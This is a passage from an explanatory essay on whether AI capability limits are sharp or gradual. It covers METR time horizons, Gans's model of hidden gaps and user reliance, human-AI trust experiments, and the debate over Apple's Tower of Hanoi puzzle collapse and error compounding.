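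Later results fit a constant failure rate less well. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times the measured one. Success rates in everyday research work also fall more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the rate should have fallen from 46% to about 21%. The two OpenAI figures correspond to a k of about 0.66. One possible reason is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may hand over a long one only when they expect the agent to manage it.

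Naam uses data from the same company to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This is a serious objection to the horizons, but not to the idea of gradual decline. If agents succeed 80% of the time at 16 minutes and nearly half the time at two to four hours, their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

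By February 2026 Ord had given up the constant failure rate and concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes that conclusion too, because the evidence for it comes from comparing different tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, reports that within long tasks the chance of failure per step instead increases as the work goes on, and that success can collapse within as few as sixteen self-directed steps.

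### What an average over many tasks can hide

METR's curves average over many tasks, so they can decline smoothly even if a model always completes some tasks and never completes others. Suppose the share it completes falls from 90% of ten-minute tasks to 10% of ten-hour tasks. The curve would slope gently, but the model would get the same result every time it repeated a task. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks partly fit this pattern.

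Averaging can also make an agent seem to become less likely to fail as it works. If, at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 16 hours for the model and the other half have a half-life of one hour, the average success rate is 73% at one hour, 36% at eight hours and 25% at sixteen. On the average curve, the model loses 27% of its successes in the first hour but only about 4% an hour between eight and sixteen hours, even though the failure rate within each task never changes. The average flattens because the model fails nearly all the harder tasks at those lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that any METR curve with a k of 1 or less could come from a mixture of this sort. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the risk of failure grows as the agent works.

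Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time if the model always or never solves each task, and 25% of the time if every task is a coin flip. GPT-5's pattern, with a third of tasks always solved, a third never solved and a third mixed, gives about 42%, assuming it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. The pattern also affects how much retrying helps. Four attempts would solve 94% of the coin-flip tasks, but only about 65% of tasks that follow GPT-5's pattern.

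METR's wider data show the same mixture. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of how much the 50% horizon shrinks if a model has to succeed four times out of four. It would stay the same if the model always or never solved each task, and it would be four times shorter if each task had a constant failure rate. On average, it is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

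Zhao's analysis compares single runs with pairs of runs. If the failure rate were constant throughout each task, requiring two successes would have the same effect as doubling the task's length. For the leading models, it had the effect of making the task only about 30% longer in METR's older data and about 43% longer in the newer data. Under Zhao's model, success on a single task would therefore fall from 90% to 10% as the task became three to five times longer. That is far steeper than METR's average curves, though not a vertical drop. The estimate assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, and this can't be tested with METR's data because no task appears at several lengths. The estimate also depends on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer data that people had been timed on, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models.

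The objection from averaging is therefore partly right. METR's curves don't show that a model's limit on any particular task is gradual, and the repeated runs suggest that it is often fairly sharp. But a user usually can't tell in advance which two-hour tasks a model will always solve and which it will never solve. If the user knows only a task's length, the average success rate at that length is still the best forecast.

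### Scores that rise together

People who expect gradual decline also point out that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If so, a model's results on familiar tests are a good predictor of how it will do elsewhere, and an unexpected collapse should be rare.

The research group Epoch AI compared models' scores on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If a single general ability is the only thing that benchmarks have in common, and affects them all equally, a correlation of 0.73 means that it explains about 73% of the differences in rank on each benchmark. Predicting one benchmark directly from another is less accurate and leaves nearly half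 of the differences unexplained.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement among current models. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This is why scores on METR's time horizons and on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, correlate highly, although current models differ on them.

The agreement led Epoch AI to create the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind it, which applies item response theory to models and whole benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of the expected score at each value of the index. Some curves are steep, so a small rise in the index brings a large rise in the score, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly as models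 improve. Others are shallow and rise over a wide range of the index.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most, to look for patterns beyond general ability. It found one large component, on which nearly all scores rise together, and a second that was only borderline distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on the second component, which Epoch AI named after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

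These results fit gradual decline, but they show little about how abruptly a model fails, because they compare models with one another. A weakness that all models share doesn't lower the correlations. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at similar rates. The correlation between the two fields could be nearly perfect despite that gap. Likewise, the six profiles that Prunty and colleagues measured had nearly the same shape, with the same weak spots. A general factor can therefore predict fairly well which of two models will do better at a task, even when both will fail it.

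## The view that a hidden limit matters more than a sharp one

On this view, the most important thing about an AI system's limit is whether users can see it. Limits do harm when someone relies on the system for a task beyond them. Users who know where the limit is can avoid those tasks, however abruptly success falls away, but users who don't know will sometimes cross the limit even if the decline is gentle.

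A pocket calculator has about the sharpest limits of any machine. It is superhuman at arithmetic but can't process a sentence of English, yet people use it without hesitation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the calculator behaving as its users expect. The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar point about can openers and hammers in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* He writes that all technologies are good at some things and bad at others, but "with AI, we don't know which is which".

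GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's two-hour tasks and always failed another third. Someone who could tell these groups apart could rely on it for a third of the work, but anyone else would have to expect it to fail about half the time.

### Tasks on a line

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, states this argument mathematically. The model places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, which drifts up and down at random along the line as Brownian motion. The variance of the difference between two tasks' answers equals the distance between the tasks, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not.

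The AI knows the correct answers at some points, which lie scattered along the line at random. For a task x between two neighbouring known points a and b, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value at x. That is the best possible guess, and its expected squared error is:

error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a and b and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the gap is a sixth of the length. In a gap of length 8, for example, the error is 0.875 at one unit from the edge, 1.5 at two units, and 2 in the middle.

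A user who relies on the AI for a task gains 1 − error/q, and a user who doesn't gains 0. The number q is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using, so it is small where mistakes are serious. The user knows the average error but not where the known points lie, so they have to choose between using the AI for everything and not using it at all.

The model has no sudden jumps in error, because error rises smoothly with distance from every known point. Any harm to the user comes from not being able to see the gaps between known points.

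### Why users meet the long gaps more often

Gans illustrates the model with a bridge. The pylons are the known points, and longer planks between them sag more. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who lists the spans finds an average of 5 metres. But a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker can accept an average of up to 6 metres, the engineer's figure makes the bridge look safe when it isn't.

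This is an example of the inspection paradox. The chance that a task picked at random from the line falls in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length, so long gaps are more likely to contain it than short ones. When the known points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ. But the nearest known point on each side of a random task is on average 1/λ away, so the gap around the task averages 2/λ. The average error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ), which is twice what someone would expect if they counted every gap once.

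More generally, the average gap that users meet is the mean gap multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. The bridge's gaps have a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres, so CV is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36, which again gives 6.8 metres. The multiplier is 1 for evenly spaced points and 2 for randomly scattered points.

Gans argues that many benchmarks work like the engineer's list, because they give each subject equal weight regardless of how much of people's work it covers. An organisation may then buy a system because it scores well, while its employees find the system not worth using. In the model, the organisation and its employees are both right, because they are averaging over different tasks.

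### What more scale changes

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with more known points. If the bridge gets twice as many pylons in the same pattern, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span the walker is on falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres. But the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, and the multiplier is still 1.36. For randomly scattered points, the multiplier is 2 at any density. Gans offers the unchanged multiplier as a reason why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

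That explanation covers only the relative unevenness. An average span of 6 metres corresponds to an average error of 1, so the walker's limit is equivalent to q = 1. On a 4-metre span the error never exceeds 1, so the walker could use the AI anywhere on the improved bridge without a loss. The problem returns if people respond to the better system by giving it work that tolerates less error. If λ doubles and q halves, the user's gain is unchanged, because in the model it depends only on the product of the two.

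It also matters where developers add the new points. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and cuts the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span instead leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the walker's average falls only to 6.6. The engineer's list averages 3.3 metres in both cases, so a benchmark that averages this way gives developers no reason to fix the worst gap first.

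### What a user gains from seeing the gaps

The original bridge, with q = 1, shows how much the user's information is worth per task, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1.

| What the user can see | Share of tasks given to the AI | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average, and uses the AI for everything | 100% | −0.13 |
| Only the average, and does without the AI | 0% | 0 |
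| Whether the task lies on a short or a long span | 20% | 0.13 |
| The expected error on each task | 43% | 0.24 |

In the last row, the user also relies on the AI for the first and last 1.17 metres of each long span, where the error is still below 1. The AI is the same in all four rows. A check that showed the user the expected error before they relied on an answer would be worth paying for if it cost less than 0.24 per task.

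With randomly scattered points, seeing the system's errors helps most when the system is almost good enough to use blindly. At the density where a blind user would just break even, a user who could see each error would hand over about 60% of tasks and gain about 0.34 per task. At four times that density, a blind user already gains 0.75 per task, and seeing the errors adds almost nothing.

### Why users learn the map slowly

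Few AI systems display a trustworthy estimate of their error on each task, so users have to learn from experience. Gans models a user who tests the AI on one task at a time, checks the answer, and assumes that similar tasks are about as reliable. The user always tests the task they are least sure about. The model then gives an upper bound on the user's remaining uncertainty about any task.

The bound falls more slowly when more features of a task affect reliability. If reliability varies unevenly from task to task, then under one version of the formula the bound shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/(d+1)), where t is the number of tests and d the number of features. Halving the bound then takes four times as many tests with one feature and about 2,000 times as many with ten.

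Gans's result puts a ceiling on the user's remaining uncertainty, which guarantees a minimum rate of learning. Gans calls this a speed limit, but it doesn't rule out learning faster. A simpler reason to expect slow learning is that the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features. If each test covers a tenth of the range of every feature, 10 tests are enough for one feature, but six features need a million. This fits Gans's observation that people soon find reliable prompts for structured, repetitive work but struggle to find them for open-ended tasks.

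Real users also have good reason not to test the tasks they are least sure about, because failures there may have serious consequences. They tend to stay with tasks that have worked, so if a new version of the AI becomes good at something they avoid, they never find out and don't benefit. Gans calls this an abstention trap.

### Where the model is too simple

Real tasks differ in subject, length, wording and much else, but the error formula holds only in one dimension. A weaker form of the inspection paradox still applies, since a random task is more likely to fall in a large empty region than a small one. But the multiplier of 1 + CV² may not hold, so the doubling for random points is an illustration, not an estimate for any actual AI system.

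Gans's model is also generous in assuming that the AI makes the best use of what it knows. Tsiokos's networks and the models that recommended walking to the car wash failed to use information they had. Gans's formula can't produce a failure right beside a known point, because the error there is always small, but Li and colleagues found such failures when they swapped a couch for a lamp. Gans's model therefore explains hidden gradual limits better than hidden sudden ones.

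The inspection paradox depends most on the assumption that users draw their tasks at random. If 80% of the tasks fell on the short spans of the bridge, users would experience an average of 3.2 metres, which is better than the engineer's figure of 5. Such clustering may well be common, because subjects that many people write about supply a lot of training data and probably a lot of requests too. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) drops the assumption and lets each organisation have its own mix of tasks. Results in use are then worse than the benchmark exactly when the organisation uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst.

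Knowing which benchmark questions a model answers reliably may not tell us how well it handles the questions people ask. *ChatBench* (2025) looked at questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly in all 50 trials when asked directly. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the user and the model still reached a wrong answer. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In 69% of them, the user's first substantive prompt wasn't a close rewording of the benchmark question, and it often left out something important. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may handle vague requests better. Still, a user can move beyond the questions a model answers with complete reliability without noticing.

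### An experiment with simple and random limits

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested which kinds of limit people can learn. In their game, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button that gave the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting paid off only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

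The rule for what made an object defective was random, so workers couldn't get better at spotting defects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object of a certain kind, such as small circles, and right about all the others. This is a cliff in the strict sense, because changing one feature of an object can take Marvin's success rate from 100% to zero.

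People learned these limits. One worker first noticed that Marvin was wrong about small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45.

Bansal and colleagues then made the limits harder in three ways:

- **A more complicated rule.** Workers scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (say, red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one.
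- **More features.** Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, which agrees with Gans's result about learning.
- **Randomness.** When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description, workers still improved with practice, though they found it harder to trust Marvin. When it failed on 85% of those objects and also on 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50%.

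People worked better with simple, non-random limits. A sharp limit was easier to learn than a blurred one if it followed a simple rule. Sharpness alone didn't make a limit easy to learn, because a sharp limit with a complicated rule was also harder to learn.

The payoffs probably exaggerate the effect of randomness. In the last condition, Marvin was right about 85% of the objects outside the description, just above the 80% needed to break even. Even workers who had learned the pattern perfectly would have earned an average of 1 cent for each of those objects they accepted, compared with 4 cents when the errors were all on one side, so they had less reason to trust Marvin. The experiment was also small, with 25 workers in each condition. The team dropped the worst-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026)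 still reports that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

What people have learned about an AI can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate version of an AI can make a person and the AI perform worse as a team, if it makes new errors on cases where people trusted the old version. Gans's model leaves this out because it assumes that an update never worsens the AI's performance on any task.

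### Showing people the limit

A limit can be harmless even if it makes no sense. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers built a fault into the AI players. One AI player stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and it had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could lure the enemies elsewhere and keep using the AI. Odd failures may not put people off much either, since errors on easy tasks didn't reduce reliance significantly more than errors on hard ones in Anthis and colleagues' experiment.

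This suggests telling users where an AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users short accounts of how the AI performs on particular groups of cases, and published profiles of a model's strengths and weaknesses would serve the same purpose for general systems. But users can learn that an AI has weaknesses without learning where they are. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study with 234 participants, some participants examined an AI's mistakes in a debugging exercise meant to teach them when to rely on it. Afterward they relied on it less, but not more appropriately.

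### When sharpness misleads

Bansal's payoffs allow a direct comparison of sharp and gradual limits. The two systems from the discussion of cliffs both have a midpoint at difficulty 7, but one has a steepness k of 1 and the other a k of 10. In this example, a user's tasks are spread evenly over difficulties 0 to 14, and accepting a right answer earns 4 cents while accepting a wrong one costs 16.

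| What the user does | Average earnings per task, k = 1 | Average earnings per task, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the curve and accepts answers only where that pays | 1.3 cents | 1.9 cents |
| Believes the limit is at 9 and accepts everything up to there | −0.5 cents | −0.3 cents |
| Accepts everything | −6 cents | −6 cents |

In every row, a user with the same information does at least as well with the sharp limit as with the gradual one. With the gradual limit, even a user who knows the curve has to stop at difficulty 5.6, because too many answers beyond that point are wrong, whereas with the sharp limit they can go on to 6.9.

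The danger of a sharp limit therefore comes from how users form their beliefs. Users who have worked only up to difficulty 6 have hardly seen the sharp system fail, so they are more likely to end up in the second or third row of the table. The argument that sharp limits mislead people holds for users who have seen only tasks on the easy side of the limit.

A sharp limit is easier to locate than a gradual one once a user tries a task beyond it. The sharp system will almost certainly fail a single task at difficulty 8, while the gradual one sometimes succeeds there, so it takes many more tasks to locate its limit. This advantage depends on the user noticing the failure. Bansal's workers learned the result of every choice at once, but a person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may find out much later or never.

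## Whether measured limits are really sharp

Testers can use puzzles to look for a sharp limit systematically, because they can make a puzzle bigger one step at a time without changing its rules. The best-known evidence of sharp limits comes from such puzzles, and since June 2025 researchers have argued about whether it reflects a limit of the models or a fault in the tests.

### Apple's puzzles

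In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles that a program can check move by move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size n |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
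| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to n |

Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and an attempt failed if it contained one wrong move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and reached almost zero at a size that differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. It couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near their limits, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more.

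Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help with Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The Hanoi prompt gave a complete procedure, but the Checker Jumping prompt gave a trial-and-error search, so the models still had to find the solution themselves. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weaker evidence that they can't follow instructions.

*A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that the study confirmed that even the latest reasoning models can't reliably reason beyond what their training covered. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a forum post, warned against inferring much about fundamental limits from the study's four puzzles.

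### The objections

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows the full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models stopped partway through a long list and explained that the pattern continued. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but Apple had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. Lawsen also asked four models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

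The objection about River Crossing was right, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the cases with six or more pairs, along with Hanoi above 12 disks. But the token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models choose to stop early. That doesn't fit Apple's records, where the first illegal move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. The programs show that the models can state the method, but not that they can carry out 255 steps of it without a mistake.

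*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

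Newer models also show these drops. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, among others, on nine puzzles and reports that accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a threshold. It places the threshold at the level of complexity where accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has a steepest point, however gentle the decline, so finding one doesn't show that the limit is sharp.

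### How small errors add up

A long puzzle can make a small, steady error rate look like a sudden limit. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes s moves with probability p^s. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it solves the Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 1.7% with 12. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

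The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy per step look large. The number of steps a model completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this number on a task that is almost pure repetition, in which a model looked up each word's number in a list and added it to a running total. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If their error rates were constant, the difference between about 99.97% and 99.84% accuracy per step would be enough to produce this fivefold gap.

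However, this explanation limits how steep the drop can be. If the error rate per move is constant, the number of moves must grow about 22-fold for success to fall from 90% to 10%. For Hanoi, that means four and a half extra disks, which is about as gradual as the curve with k = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell much faster. If its near-perfect result with five disks was 95%, the same accuracy per move would have given it 66% with eight disks, but it scored almost zero. Its first mistake typically came in the first 50 moves, but at that accuracy only about 8% of attempts would have contained a mistake that early.

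The error rate per move must therefore have risen between five disks and eight. Sinha and colleagues saw such a rise within single tasks. When they edited a model's history to contain more mistakes, it made more mistakes afterwards. Its accuracy also declined somewhat when the history contained no mistakes. Models that wrote out their reasoning first were not affected by their earlier mistakes, so this effect can't fully explain Apple's results, which came from reasoning models.

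Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest another cause. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. In their account, slight inaccuracies in attention add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for the chance of a fully correct answer has two adjustable settings, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to:

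accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

As task length doubles three times, accuracy falls from 98% to 63%, then to 22%, then to 6%. Accuracy drops from 90% to 10% when tasks become 4.7 times as long, whereas with a constant error rate they would have to become 22 times as long.

They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts. In one of the eight tasks, the models had to write the first c moves of a Hanoi puzzle with ten disks. The prompt contained the method, and shuffled disk labels ruled out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed at large c, as in Apple's study, but it followed the smooth curve that the formula predicts. A constant, independent error rate didn't fit the data well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. The formula did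 fit once the prompt imposed a single method.

The collapse Apple measured is steeper than a constant error rate would produce, but a gradual process could still cause it. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated noise explains it better than a failure of reasoning does. Their evidence covers only repetitive tasks that a short program could solve.

### Checking every move

If errors accumulate, correcting them along the way should move the limit. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning stage, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system requests each move separately, giving the model only the method, the current position and the previous move. It repeats each request until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. It also throws away answers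 that are too long or badly formatted, because those are more often wrong.

Suppose only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If each vote is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of v votes, the chance of completing s moves is:

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)^(−s)

The table shows the result for 99.9% accuracy per vote.

| Disks | One answer per move | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes |
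|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 36% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 1.7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% |
| 22 | 0% | 1.5% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 34% |

Each extra vote in the required lead moves the curve about ten disks to the right, but the success rate still falls from 90% to 10% over four and a half disks. Error correction therefore moves the limit without making the drop less steep.

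Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. This suggests that individual moves don't get harder in larger puzzles, and that errors rose between five and eight disks because the model had to write the whole list at once. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when it worked on a few moves at a time, but that test had no voting and, like Apple's main tests, didn't supply the method, so it doesn't contradict Meyerson and colleagues' success.

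*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, in which a model computes an MD5 checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The system repeats the basic arithmetic and compares the answers to make it reliable. The result only modestly challenges the idea that errors must build up, because a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would complete all 196 steps 82% of the time without any correction.

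### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting works when a model's mistakes are scattered, so that the right answer is the most common one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this holds for Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They gave models the best strategy and the current position and asked for one move at a time. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any Hanoi move was at most 8%. In Checker Jumping, the error rate was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. These hard steps appeared for o4-mini starting at 12 checkers of each colour and for GPT-5.2 at 15, both on a low reasoning setting.

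Voting can't repair a step that the model usually gets wrong, because the wrong answer wins the vote. It can also make the limit sharper, by turning a moderate decline in the model's accuracy into a sudden drop in the system's. If the model is right 60% of the time on its worst step and the system accepts a move once it leads by ten votes, the system will accept the right move 98% of the time. If the model's accuracy on that step falls to 40%, the system will accept the right move only 2% of the time.

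Different models mostly had different hard steps, so the difficulty depends more on the model than on the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé also found a partial remedy. When the votes disagree, their system asks for the next eight moves instead of one, from both the current position and the previous one, and takes its votes from those longer answers. Generating the moves that follow seems to help the model reject a bad one. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, whereas the version that asked only for single moves failed beyond 11.

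### Puzzles with thresholds of their own

Some drops in performance come from the puzzle. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve even those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat that size can get at most five pairs across, and very few sequences of moves work. The researchers compare this to a phase transition, like the sudden change from water to ice.

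Computer scientists know this pattern from random logic formulas. In a common version, each formula is a list of conditions, and each condition involves three randomly chosen statements, with a specified value of true or false for each. A condition is met if at least one of its three statements has the specified value. When there are few conditions per statement, nearly every formula has a solution that meets all its conditions. Around 4.3 conditions per statement, the share of formulas with a solution drops abruptly, and the drop is sharper for larger formulas. Search programs usually take longest near that point, because formulas with fewer conditions have many solutions and those with many more quickly lead to contradictions.

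A tester who increases the number of conditions could therefore see a model's accuracy fall sharply and then recover. The number of conditions is a poor measure of difficulty for the same reason as the number of pairs in River Crossing. Before treating a drop as a limit of the model, a tester should check that the tasks beyond it have solutions and how well an ordinary search program performs on them.

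### Jumps between model sizes

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones. A leading example was arithmetic, which appeared suddenly at 13 billion parameters.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps in AI capability come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit, the improvement looked gradual. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined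 in a large benchmark collection appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

The argument about Hanoi also applies when the models get larger instead of the puzzles getting shorter. Sinha and colleagues found a clear example in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. A tester who looked only at whether the models completed a long task might conclude that the larger ones had gained a new ability.

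Schaeffer explains how a jump can arise without any sudden change in the model, but the jump can still matter. Someone who needs a correct invoice total can't use one with nine of its ten digits right. For that person, the all-or-nothing score is the better measure, and the model really goes from useless to useful over a fairly small range of sizes. A score that gives partial credit is better for forecasting, because it shows improvement before the jump.

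A jump on a single-step task, such as the car wash question, is harder to explain away, since small errors can't compound across steps. Even there, Li and colleagues found that a smooth change inside the models underlay the abrupt change in the answer.

### When a drop belongs to the system

A tester needs repeated runs to tell a low success rate from zero. Even 25 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, and 10 failures with up to about 26%. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and collapsed at nine. With the same accuracy per move, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles on average, and it would fail 25 out of 25 attempts a little over 40% of the time.

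Repeated runs also have to be able to give different results. Apple ran R1 again at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words, and its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Apple took this as evidence that random slips in long answers weren't the main cause of the collapse. But at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Since there is only one Hanoi puzzle of each size, its score can only be close to 0% or close to 100%, and any limit measured this way will look sharp.

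Graded scoring shows whether a model's work gets worse at the point where its all-or-nothing score collapses. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, one graded measure is the number of correct moves before the first mistake. In Apple's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The all-or-nothing score doesn't show this difference because it was close to zero at both sizes. If the graded measure also drops abruptly, small errors compounding over many moves can't be the only cause.

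A test can show whether a decline is sudden or gradual only if its difficulty rises in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a drop in success between eight and nine disks may have been gradual over the 256 moves in between. Raju and Netrapalli avoided this problem by keeping ten disks and varying how many moves they asked for, with about 200 attempts at each length.

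Finally, the tester has to rule out a cap on resources. If the limit moves when the model has more tokens, steps or time, the cap caused it. A failure on 13-disk Hanoi with a 64,000-token cap is uninformative because the answer doesn't fit. A failure at eight disks passes this check because the answer uses only about 4% of the cap.

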